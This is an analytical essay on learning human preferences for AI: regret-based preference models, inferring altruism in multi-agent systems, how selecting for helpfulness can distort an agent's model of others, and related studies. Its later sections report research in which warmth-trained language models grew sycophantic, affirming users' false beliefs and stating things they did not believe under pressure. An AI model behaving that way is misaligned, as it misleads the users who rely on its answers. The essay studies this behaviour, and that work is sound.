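Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every move. One clip shows it making two moves towards its destination, and another shows two moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them. But the van in the second clip has lost two points driving the wrong way and will lose two more getting back. This four-point loss compared with the best possible behaviour is called regret. If people choose by regret, the choice formula predicts that σ(4), or 98%, will prefer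 the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips to argue that the partial-return model misses something that people notice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model fits people's stated preferences better, and that the choice of model affects how well the learned reward functions perform.

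Mistaking a means for an end becomes more serious when the environment changes. A move towards a destination is good only because of where the destination is. If a reward model interprets people's approval of the move as evidence that they want it for its own sake, it may keep rewarding the move after the destination has changed.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could change how people turn rewards into answers. They taught participants the point values in a delivery game so everyone judged by the same reward function. In the first experiment, 124 people compared pairs of clips. Some saw each clip's partial return, others saw its regret, and the rest saw neither. Seeing either measure moved people's answers towards the preference model based on that measure, although nobody told them to use it.

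In a second experiment, training people to calculate either partial return or regret had a similar effect. When people trained in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, but they note that people without training already answered largely according to regret. In a third experiment, changing only the wording of the question moved people towards the intended model in some settings.

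Two groups of raters who want the same things could therefore produce different reward models because they received different instructions. The effect applies mainly to sequences of actions. When people judge a single chatbot response, as in most language-model training, the competing models largely coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. This affects any kind of rating, and the resulting answers reflect what people want for others as well as for themselves.

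### The altruism weight

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two. An agent's intrinsic reward, r, is what it wants for itself. Its altruism weight, λ, says how much it cares about others. In a group of n agents, agent i acts to maximise an effective reward:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of rₖ over the other n − 1 agents)

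An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 cares about the others' average reward as much as its own. An agent with a negative λ gains from others' losses. If every agent has λ = −1, the effective rewards always add up to zero, as in chess. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all have the same effective reward and cooperate fully.

The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, that each agent has the same λ towards everyone, and that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on its own action and the state of the world. The third assumption is the least restrictive, because the state can include anything others have done.

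Suppose A has a fruit that A values at 1 and B values at 2, and A's altruism weight is 0.8. Keeping the fruit is worth 1 to A, and giving it away is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so A gives it to B. An observer who assumes A is self-interested will conclude that A dislikes fruit.

When A is paired with C, who values the fruit at 1, giving it away is worth only 0.8 to A, so A keeps it. An observer who knows how much B and C value the fruit can combine this choice with the earlier gift to B. If a is the value of the fruit to A, the gift to B shows that 2λ > a, and the refusal to give it to C shows that a > λ. Both can be true only if λ is positive, and then a must be positive too, which means that A cares about other people and also likes fruit.

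If A's choices are noisy, the choice formula gives the log-odds that A keeps the fruit as a − λv, where v is the partner's value for it. How often A keeps the fruit with each partner then determines a and λ exactly. A keeps it 35% of the time with B, who values it at 2, and 55% of the time with C, who values it at 1. These frequencies correspond to log-odds of −0.6 and 0.2. The log-odds differ by 0.8 and the partners' values differ by 1, so λ = 0.8 and a = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. If B and C had valued the fruit equally, the second pairing would not have helped separate a from λ.

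### Watching agents in several groups

The observer usually doesn't know what the partners want and has to learn it from their choices, which may also be altruistic. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can still learn everything it needs by watching the agents in different groups. Their results assume that the observer knows exactly how each agent behaves and how noisy its choices are, and that every agent responds to the others' behavior according to the choice formula.

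If the observer sees only one group, intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even if it knows every λ, much as they do for a single agent in a single environment. If it sees each agent in two groups, and the other members' behaviour differs enough between the two groups, it can determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant. Adding one agent can be enough, since three agents in a two-player game can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them.

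In the proof, which Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) give in full in the preprint, an observer has the wrong λ for A. A different intrinsic reward for A might explain A's behaviour in one group, but it would fail in the other, where A's partners behave differently. The observer could instead rescale the partners' intrinsic rewards to offset the error in λ, but those rewards also drive the partners' own behaviour, which would then no longer match what the observer saw.

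The condition that behaviour differs enough between groups is hard to check in practice, so Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend using whatever groups are available and estimating the probability of different rewards and altruism weights. Their preferred method first estimates how the agents behave, then favours rewards under which that behaviour is close to what each agent should do, given the others' behaviour.

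They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states. The four available agents could form four groups of three, and each method received 200 records of 1,000 steps. Random guessing would produce an altruism error of 1. The last column compares each method's error in intrinsic rewards with that of the best method.

| Method | Altruism error | Error in intrinsic rewards, relative to the best |
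|---|---|---|
| Preferred method, four groups | 0.024 | 1.0 |
| Preferred method, one group | 0.352 | 7.3 |
| Method that assumes the choice formula, four groups | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Method that assumes the choice formula, one group | 0.059 | 1.8 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method, one group | 0.855 | 23 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method, one group | 3.313 | 24 |

Using several groups greatly improved the preferred method without increasing the total amount of data. The method that assumes the choice formula did surprisingly well with one group, but the simulated agents followed that formula exactly, and people wouldn't. It was also less reliable in games with four players.

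### A kitchen where kindness backfires

The second experiment used a small kitchen based on Overcooked. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver dishes, one to cook, and one to do both. All were selfish or slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred each chef's intrinsic rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI that gave its partner's inferred rewards a weight anywhere from −8 to 8. They measured how well the partner did compared with a partner whose AI knew the true rewards.

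The preferred method's error in the partner's results was 0.025 when it had learned from all three pairs and 0.330 when it had learned from one. MAMQL's error was 0.450, and an AI that copied the chefs had an error of 0.548. With three pairs, the preferred method came close to the ideal at every weight, although it had never seen an altruistic chef.

With MAMQL, making the AI more altruistic did not help its partner and sometimes left the partner worse off. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to rewards that still mixed the chefs' own wants with their attitudes to each other. They warn that AI systems tuned to "be kind" using such rewards may behave adversarially.

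In the fruit example, an observer who assumes self-interest and watches A only with B estimates that fruit is worth −0.6 to A. Using this estimate, an AI that gives A's rewards a weight of 1 would sacrifice up to 0.6 of its own reward to keep fruit away from A. With a weight of 5, it would sacrifice up to 3. Fruit is actually worth 1 to A, so A loses 1 each time, and giving A's rewards more weight makes the AI willing to sacrifice more to cause that loss.

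### Learning from a population of altruists

In a society of altruists, this error would affect nearly everyone. Suppose everyone has λ = 0.8 and people value a fruit at 1 on average. An observer who assumes self-interest and averages the log-odds over many pairings will estimate the value at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Another population with the same wants but λ = 0.2 would appear to value the fruit at 0.8.

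The error affects only things that people can give up for one another. If people also value a walk alone at 1, and the walk doesn't affect anyone else, the observer will estimate its value correctly. A helper trained on the altruists will then rate a walk at five times the value of a fruit, although people value the two equally. Gathering data from more altruists doesn't help, because the observer makes the same mistake about all of them.

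Villin and Dimitrakakis's results suggest regrouping the agents as a remedy, since they don't require any agent to be selfish. They require only that the agents' partners behave differently enough, and a simulation's designers can regroup its agents whenever they like. Whether this works depends on the model's assumptions, two of which look doubtful for people and for agents meant to resemble people.

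One assumption is that everybody gives the same weight, λ, to what anyone else wants. Suppose A values the fruit at 1, while B, who is A's friend, and C, who is a stranger, both value it at 2. If A's λ is 0.8 for friends and 0.2 for strangers, A gives the fruit to B (1.6 against 1) but not to C (0.4 against 1). An observer who assumes a single λ has to explain the difference some other way, most obviously by concluding that C wants the fruit less. A preference model learned from people who favour their own group could therefore underestimate how much outsiders want things. A person's λ can also change over time, as it seemed to among the Overcooked players who had received help.

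The other doubtful assumption is that agents know what their partners want. Suppose A wrongly believes that B values the fruit at 2, when B values it at only 0.5. A makes the same choices as before, with log-odds of −0.6 with B and 0.2 with C. An observer who knows B's true value, and assumes that A knows it too, solves a − 0.5λ = −0.6 and a − λ = 0.2 and gets λ = −1.6 and a = −1.4. A therefore appears to dislike fruit and to be spiteful toward its partners. The higher an agent's altruism weight, the more its choices depend on its beliefs about others, and the more a false belief distorts what an observer learns about the agent.

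## How selecting for altruism can distort the model of others

Selecting for altruism could make an agent's beliefs about other people less accurate. The commenter who proposed the spider thought experiment suggested two ways this could happen. Believing that others are kind may make an agent more helpful, in which case selecting the most helpful agents also selects for agents that overestimate how kind others are. Altruists may also assume that other people want the same things they do, which psychologists call projection.

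### Why a flattering belief makes an agent more helpful

People tend to be kinder to those they think are kind. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, represents this by letting A's altruism weight towards B depend on A's opinion of B:

λ = (a_A + m × a_B) / (1 + m)

Here a_A is A's own kindness and a_B is how kind A believes B to be, both on a scale from −1 (spiteful) to 1 (altruistic). The number m, between 0 and 1, is how much B's kindness matters to A.

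Suppose a_A is 0.3, m is 0.5, and A has a fruit that A values at 1 and B values at 3. If A correctly believes that a_B is 0.1, then λ is 0.23 and giving the fruit away is worth 0.7 to A, so A keeps it. If A wrongly believes that a_B is 0.7, then λ is 0.43 and giving the fruit away is worth 1.3, so A gives it to B. A would have made the same choice with an accurate belief and an a_A of 0.6, so nobody can tell from this choice whether A is kind or mistaken.

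Levine's evidence comes mainly from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Players rejected many greedy demands, so some must have been willing to give up money to hurt the other player. But the players making demands came from the same population, so if spite were a fixed trait, they should have asked for much more than they did. The model fits better if a greedy demand makes the other player think worse of whoever made it, and Levine concludes that m is above zero. This evidence is indirect because the experiments recorded choices, not beliefs. Language models show a similar association. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o agents with moral preferences scored 0.81–0.90 on one measure of what they expected from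 a counterpart, against 0.31–0.40 for self-interested ones.

A flattering belief can also reduce help. If A is sure that B's friends will look after B, A may leave it to them. The commenter's argument holds only if this effect is the weaker of the two.

### Selecting the top 1%

Suppose that an agent's helpfulness is

h = g + b

where g is its concern for others and b is how much it overestimates their altruism. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently. The agents are therefore right about one another on average. Designers can see only h, and they keep the top 1%.

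The standard deviation of h is √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected agents have an average h of 2.67 × 1.41 ≈ 3.8. Concern and overestimation contribute equally, so the average b is about 1.9. A typical survivor overestimates others' altruism to a greater degree than 97% of the original population did, although the designers never wanted this. If the survivors' descendants vary around the new average as widely as the first generation did, a second round of selection adds another 1.9 to the average b.

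### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from a paper on British monetary policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, reprinted from 1975), Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. In recollections reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a humorous, throwaway line, but adds that monetary relationships seemed to break down most severely for the measures authorities had targeted.

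In the model, helpful agents tend to care about others. The correlation between h and g is 0.71 across all agents, but only 0.30 among the top 1%.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of the law, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. Designers who see an h of 3.8 can calculate that g is probably about 1.9. This corrects the designers' opinion of the agent, but the agent still overestimates everyone's altruism and will act on that belief after release.

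The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same formula, a measure equal to the true goal plus an independent error. It proves that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers goes to zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If huge errors are common enough compared with equally extreme values of the goal, the correlation becomes negative, and stricter selection does harm.

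A small change to the model has a similar effect. Suppose 99% of agents are perfectly accurate and 1% overestimate others' altruism by 5. If the designers keep the top 10% on h, the selected agents' average concern is 1.6, but if they keep only the top 1%, it falls to 0.26, because about 95% of those selected overestimate others' altruism and have close to ordinary concern themselves. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a comparable example for language models, in which a response that appears only 2% of the time earns the highest reward despite being the worst of three.

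### Scoring results instead of effort

So far, the designers have rewarded agents for trying to help. They could instead reward agents for how well the recipients fare, and an agent would need an accurate model of people to score well.

Overestimating someone's altruism can hurt them. Suppose B has a fruit that B values at 1 and C values at 2. If a helper wants to please B and believes that B's altruism weight is 0.8, it will give the fruit to C, because it expects B to value C's enjoyment at 1.6. If B's weight is really 0.2, B values C's enjoyment at only 0.4 and loses 0.6 overall. The same mistake would lead a simulated human to expect the spiders to give up live prey willingly.

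A score that charges for such errors might be

g + b − 2b²

The b term is the extra help that a flattering belief produces, and 2b² is the harm from misjudging people, which is slight for small errors but grows quickly as they get larger. The score is highest where its slope, 1 − 4b, is zero, which gives b = 0.25. A slight overestimate raises the score because the extra help outweighs the harm.

| How designers select | Average overestimate (b) | Average concern (g) |
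|---|---|---|
| Top 1% on g + b | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Top 10% on g + b | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% on g + b, if b varies half as much | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Top 1% on g + b, if g and b have a correlation of −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% on g + b − 0.1b² | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Top 1% on g + b − 2b² | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Penalizing errors properly almost eliminates the overestimate. It also selects agents with more concern for others, because a deluded agent can no longer outscore a caring one. Whether selection for altruism distorts an agent's model of others therefore depends on what the designers score. Cannell's proposal includes both kinds of score. Human judges who rate how altruistic an agent's behaviour looks may reward something close to h, while the test in which other agents choose whose world to live in penalizes errors.

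The overestimate also depends on the size of the penalty for errors. If the score subtracts c × b², the best b is 1/(2c). When c is 0.1, the best b is 5, and the survivors overestimate others' altruism nearly as much as they would with no penalty. c would be small if recipients were too polite to complain or never found out what they missed.

The other rows change the assumptions about the agents. The overestimate shrinks a lot if agents' beliefs vary less than their concern does, as they might if everyone has plenty of evidence about everyone else. It shrinks less if caring agents tend to understand people better, which the negative correlation represents.

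The model also assumes that b stays the same throughout an agent's life. An agent that lives among others will see them behave selfishly and should correct its opinion of them. If two agents start with the same flattering belief, the one that ignores this evidence will help more, so a score based on h would favour the agent that learns less.

### False beliefs that benefit the believer

Agents in Cannell's simulated societies also compete to survive, but this competition won't necessarily remove those with false beliefs before the designers score anyone. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) shows that a false belief can help an agent by changing how others treat it.

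For example, suppose two neighbours share a garden. A neighbour who puts in effort x while the other puts in y gets x(1 + y) − x², so the best x is (1 + y)/2. If both have accurate beliefs, each puts in 1 and gets 1. Suppose instead that the first neighbour always believes the second will put in 0.75 more than they do, and the second knows this. The first puts in 1.5, the second responds with 1.25, and the first gets 1.125. The first neighbour does better than with accurate beliefs, and the second does better still, with 1.56.

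The optimist benefits only if the second neighbour responds to the optimist's belief. If the second neighbour had kept to an effort of 1, the optimist would have put in 1.375 and got only 0.86. Heller and Winter require believers to be committed to their belief and others to respond to it. They find that false beliefs don't change the possible outcomes if either player has an action that is best whatever the other does. In two broad classes of games where one player's investment benefits the other, including games like the garden, each player in a stable outcome expects the other to invest at least as much as the other really does. In a less common class, stable beliefs are pessimistic instead. Heller and Winter also note that learning may correct beliefs that harm their holder but can reinforce beliefs that benefit them.

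In one respect, this supports the commenter's claim more strongly than the h = g + b model does, because it doesn't require designers who reward the wrong thing. But the beliefs are about what a partner will do, and an agent could be wrong about that while knowing what the partner wants.

*Why humans might help strangers* describes simulations by Delton and colleagues that seem to support the same conclusion. Cooperating with someone you will never meet again is a small loss, while cheating someone you will meet again can be a large one, so selection favours agents that treat new acquaintances as if they will meet again. However, agents don't need a false belief to do this. If the second error is ten times as harmful as the first, an agent that correctly estimates a 20% chance of meeting again should cooperate, just as it should if it were certain. Selection acts on what agents do, so it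 favours a false belief only if an accurate one would lead to worse results.

### When projection is reasonable

Psychologists have often treated projection as a mistake, which they call the false consensus effect. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, argues that some projection is correct, because a person's own preference is a sample of one from their group.

Suppose someone has no idea what share, p, of their group wants company, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their estimate starts at 1/2. If they then notice that they want company themselves, they should give each value of p a weight in proportion to p, since that is how likely a member of such a group is to want company. The new estimate is

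∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Someone in the same group who wants quiet should estimate 1/3. They disagree, but each has reasoned correctly from what they know. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give Dawes's general formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), for someone who has observed n members of a large group and found that k have the preference.

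Dawes answers the objection that people are not random draws from their own point of view by arguing that their own response is as informative about the group as any other member's. Anyone who thinks a single observation should have no effect would also have to ignore 100,000 observations, since these could arrive one at a time. In a small example, a third of a group agrees with one statement and two-thirds with another. Members who estimate the share agreeing as 5/9 for statements they agree with and 4/9 for those they don't have an average squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.028 for members who always guess 1/2.

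The argument works only if the observation is a random draw, as Krueger and Clement point out, and selection makes the draw non-random. If designers keep only altruists, every survivor is an altruist, however rare altruists were in the original population. A survivor's own altruism is then no evidence about that population, and its estimate of the share of altruists should stay at 1/2. A survivor that applies Dawes's formula to itself will estimate 2/3. If altruists are instead ten times as likely to survive as others, the correct estimate is 0.56. An agent also can't rely on noticing that it is unusual, since people with atypical views projected as much as typical people did in an experiment by Krueger and Clement.

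The argument also fails when the agent models a different population, because its own preference is then a sample from the wrong group. Dawes mentions MBA students whose answers to a consumer survey tended to be the opposite of the consumers' answers. For them, projecting their own preferences onto consumers was worse than ignoring those preferences.

An agent that counts its own preference as only one observation soon recovers from the error this causes. Suppose it wants company and watches 20 people in a new town, 6 of whom want company. It estimates the share who want company at 8/23, or 35%, while an agent that left itself out would estimate 7/22, or 32%. But an agent that gives its own preference as much weight as 20 other people would estimate 27/42, or 64%, and wrongly conclude that most people want company.

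Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, build projection into agents on purpose. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, applies the same predictor to what happens to others, and uses the results to decide how much to help them. In one game, agents have to clean a river, which brings no immediate reward, so that apples will grow for everyone.

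In the main experiments, all agents receive the same reward for the same events, so an agent's own reward is a good guide to everyone else's. The best projecting agents did as well as agents with access to others' true rewards in two of the three games. In the third, where the projecting agents' estimates were weakest, the agents with true rewards produced more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. Mohamed and colleagues note that when agents' rewards differ, projection estimates what the projecting agent would receive in another agent's place, rather than what the other agent receives.

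A simulated society of similar agents resembles those main experiments. Projection accurately predicts what others want there, so scoring agents on recipients' welfare would not remove it, and might even favour it because it takes little computation. After the agents move to a population with different wants, projection gives wrong answers.

### Accuracy about whom

The score that penalises errors has the same limitation, because it can penalise only errors about the people present in training. Suppose the simulated population is more altruistic than humans by 2 on the scale that measures b. An agent with the ideal b of 0.25 in the simulation will overestimate humans' altruism by 2.25 unless it revises its belief. That belief added 0.25 − 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 to its score in training, but by the same formula it subtracts 7.9 among humans. An agent that underestimated the simulated population's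 altruism by 2 would have been exactly right about humans, but its belief would have lowered its training score by 10, so the designers would almost certainly have discarded it.

A more capable agent could do more damage with the same wrong model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its formal setting, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward function causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information was used to specify that function. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximising an imperfect reward function can still improve on the current situation.

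Selection on recipients' welfare would give better protection if it favoured agents that check what people are like. But checking takes time and effort, and in a uniform population an agent that already has the right belief does just as well without it. Suppose checking lowers an agent's score by 0.1 points. An agent with one fixed belief about everybody loses an average of 2s² points because recipients differ, where s is the standard deviation of their altruism. Checking therefore improves the score only if s is above about 0.22. In a simulated village whose members are more alike than that, selection would favour agents that are right about their neighbours and don't check.

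## Evidence from people and from language models trained for a trait

Whether selecting for altruism distorts an agent's model of others depends on how concern for others is related to accuracy about them in practice. Psychologists have compared more and less prosocial people, and AI researchers have compared language models before and after training for traits such as warmth.

Both comparisons are hard to interpret. Two people who expect different things from strangers may both be reasoning well from different experience, so the difference isn't necessarily an error. A language model that gives worse answers after training may still represent the right estimate internally but have learned to give a different one.

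### What cooperative people expect from others

Psychologists often measure prosociality by social value orientation, which is how someone prefers to divide resources between themselves and another person. Prosocial people value the other person's share, while "proself" people care mainly about their own. The measure predicts behaviour well. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites a meta-analysis in which 81 of 82 papers reported that prosocial people cooperate significantly more than proself people.

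Prosocial people also seem to expect more cooperation. *Interbrain Synchrony in the Expectation of Cooperation Behavior* cites earlier work that found this, and *Social value orientation and college students' aggressive behaviors* adds that egoistic people are more suspicious of others' intentions. But the difference can be small. In an experiment with 95 people, *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* found that prosocial participants expected members of their own group to contribute 4.75 on average, compared with 4.21 for proself participants. If the two kinds of people had the same expectations, a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time.

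Participants who expected more from their group also sacrificed more for it (a correlation of 0.45). That fits the idea that a flattering belief about the group makes people more helpful, but projection would produce the same correlation.

These figures don't show who made the larger error. If group members contributed 5, the proself participants did, and if they contributed 4, the prosocial participants did. By Dawes's argument, both kinds of participant might have reasoned correctly.

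Kelley and Stahelski's classic 1970 study suggested that competitive people are the ones who misjudge others. They expect almost everyone to compete, while cooperative people expect a mixture. Kelley and Stahelski argued that competitive people provoke the behaviour they expect. Suppose 60% of people will cooperate with anyone who cooperates, but nobody keeps cooperating with someone who doesn't. A cooperative person then meets cooperation 60% of the time, and a competitive person soon meets none. Each can predict their own next encounter, but the competitive person is badly wrong about how people treat anyone else.

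This is evidence against the commenter's claim, at least for people who learn about others by dealing with them. To test the claim directly, researchers would compare prosocial people's forecasts with what their partners then did, and pay participants for accuracy. Without payment, a prosocial participant might give a high forecast out of politeness or hope while expecting less.

### Concern and accuracy about feelings

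Psychologists also study empathic accuracy, or how well one person can infer what another is thinking and feeling. In a method named after William Ickes, one person reports their thoughts and feelings at particular moments, and another tries to infer them. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* collected 79 papers that used some version of this method. Some linked accuracy with kind or helpful behaviour, but according to the review, it is too simple to expect people who read others well to be kind to them.

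The strongest positive result here is in *I Know How You Feel*, where people who scored higher on warmth and altruism were better at judging others' feelings. The correlation was 0.35, but with only about 50 participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.57. *The impact of briefly observing faces in opaque facial masks* found a weaker link between empathic concern and recognising emotions in faces. The correlation was 0.23 for masked faces and 0.09 for unmasked faces, which is indistinguishable from zero.

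A group can also report more concern for others than another group does but judge their emotions less accurately. In *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain*, British participants reported more concern than Chinese participants for people they watched on video (2.02 against 1.21), but the Chinese participants judged those people's emotions about half a standard deviation more accurately. Some of the difference in concern may come from how people in the two countries use rating scales.

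Taken at face value, the positive correlations imply that selecting for warmth would slightly improve accuracy. The warmest 1% of people average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean for warmth, so their accuracy would be 0.93 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation is 0.35, and 0.24 if it is 0.09. However, designers who select for helpful behaviour rather than warmth would still be selecting for any flattering beliefs that make people helpful. Recognising a feeling is also only part of knowing what someone wants, since a simulated human who could tell that a spider was miserable over its prepared meal would still have to work out why.

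### Training language models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people, instructing it to make the replies warmer but keep the content the same. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with its original version on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

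The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

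Training doesn't seem to have removed much of the models' knowledge. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A model that had lost a fact would presumably get it wrong whatever the user's mood, so the larger effect of sadness also suggests that training changed how readily the models gave correct answers they could still produce.

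Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was responsible by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. But a cold style may improve accuracy, so a better control would use the original replies.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran that control. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, with either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table shows the drop in accuracy, averaged over the three models, on three of the tests that both studies used.

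| Test | Fall after training on original replies | Fall after training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost in warmth training to distributional shift, because the training data were long, casual conversations and the tests ask single factual questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm replies did not change accuracy on questions about common misconceptions in two models and reduced it by 2 points in the third.

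The two controls don't necessarily contradict each other. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters on roughly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used, and heavy training on unrelated material probably harms small models more. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models. Warmth may well have caused the errors in those models, but the figures for their smallest model probably include damage that any such training would have done.

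Both studies also tested knowledge of the world rather than knowledge of people. A warm model that agrees with a sad user may be acting as though the user would prefer comfort to a correct answer, which could be an error about what the user wants. The studies could not check this because the users were invented for the tests.

### Changed answers and changed beliefs

One of Shi and colleagues' tests, MASK, distinguishes what a model believes from what it says. It establishes the model's belief with neutral questions, then pressures the model to say something else. Training on warm replies that resembled the tests reduced honesty on this measure from 0.50 to 0.27 in one model, from 0.31 to 0.22 in another and from 0.68 to 0.55 in the third. Their accuracy on common misconceptions barely changed. The models mostly kept their correct beliefs but contradicted them more often.

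That training had no version with the original replies, so something other than warmth may have caused some of the fall. But Shi and colleagues also trained three versions that were warm only in emotional conversations and direct, firm or professional elsewhere. All three scored higher for honesty than their uniformly warm counterparts (0.42, 0.51 and 0.62). The test has only 125 items, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

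If a model still has the right answer, an instruction may be enough to bring it out. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven of them more likely to be too cold, so it changed the models' general manner as well as their sycophancy.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found another case in which training hid knowledge. They trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves. Compared with models trained on the opposite belief, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" to questions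 they had answered correctly.

A result from the same study supports the worry about projection. Wu and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire about 96 situations, in which each possible reply expressed one of six beliefs about oneself. After training, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on the parts of the questionnaire that the training hadn't covered. When the researchers asked instead about a person called Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, the answers changed by nearly as much. Training the models' own reactions had therefore changed their predictions about a stranger, without any evidence about that person. The questionnaire has no correct answers for Jordan, so the size of the error is unknown. A model trained to react generously might also expect more generosity from other people, but none of the six beliefs was about altruism,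 so that needs a separate test.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained the belief instead of the trait. They generated four matched sets of documents about people who use AI assistants. In one set, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. The other two describe people pursuing legitimate goals of their own or simply finishing a task. They then trained copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

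The copies also differed internally. In the original model, the researchers had found a pattern of activity that separated true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, such as cities. By that measure, each trained copy represented its own documents' account of users as truer than the alternatives. The study is one of the few with evidence that training changed a model's belief about people and not just its answers.

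The belief also affected generosity. In a trust game, the model received $10 and could send any part of it to another player, who received triple that amount and could return some. Copies trained on helpful users sent more to strangers than copies trained on exploitative users did. They also sent an average of $4.30 to a person whose record showed ten exchanges, all exploitative, while the copies trained on exploitative users sent $0.08. This looks like a flattering belief that persists despite contrary evidence. However, both kinds of copy sent nothing when the record showed only three exploitative exchanges, which is hard to explain.

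These results support the first step in the commenter's argument, that thinking well of others makes an agent more generous. But generosity doesn't always rise with the return an agent expects. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, the copies trained on helpful users sent a stranger $3.40 and the others sent $1.10, yet the more generous copies expected slightly less back if they sent everything ($12.60 against $13.20).

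### Assistants as predictors of people

Developers train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant, largely by rewarding responses that people approve of. This rewards a kind of helpfulness, though it isn't selection for altruism. Base models are widely available for comparison.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. They measured how closely each model's probabilities for the possible choices matched what people did. The table shows the number of pairs in which each type of model matched more closely, excluding pairs in which neither model predicted well or one didn't reliably choose among the options.

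| What people were doing | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Playing a game once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-training helped with isolated decisions and hurt once players had a history with each other. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people then bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which raters wouldn't approve of in a chatbot. They explain the change with a formula for the best possible result of standard post-training:

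π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to response x, r(x) is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. Suppose a base model correctly gives a 60% chance that a player will forgive an insult and a 40% chance that they will retaliate. If forgiveness earns 1 more unit of reward than retaliation and β is 0.5, post-training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by e², or about 7.4, which raises the predicted chance of forgiveness to 92%.

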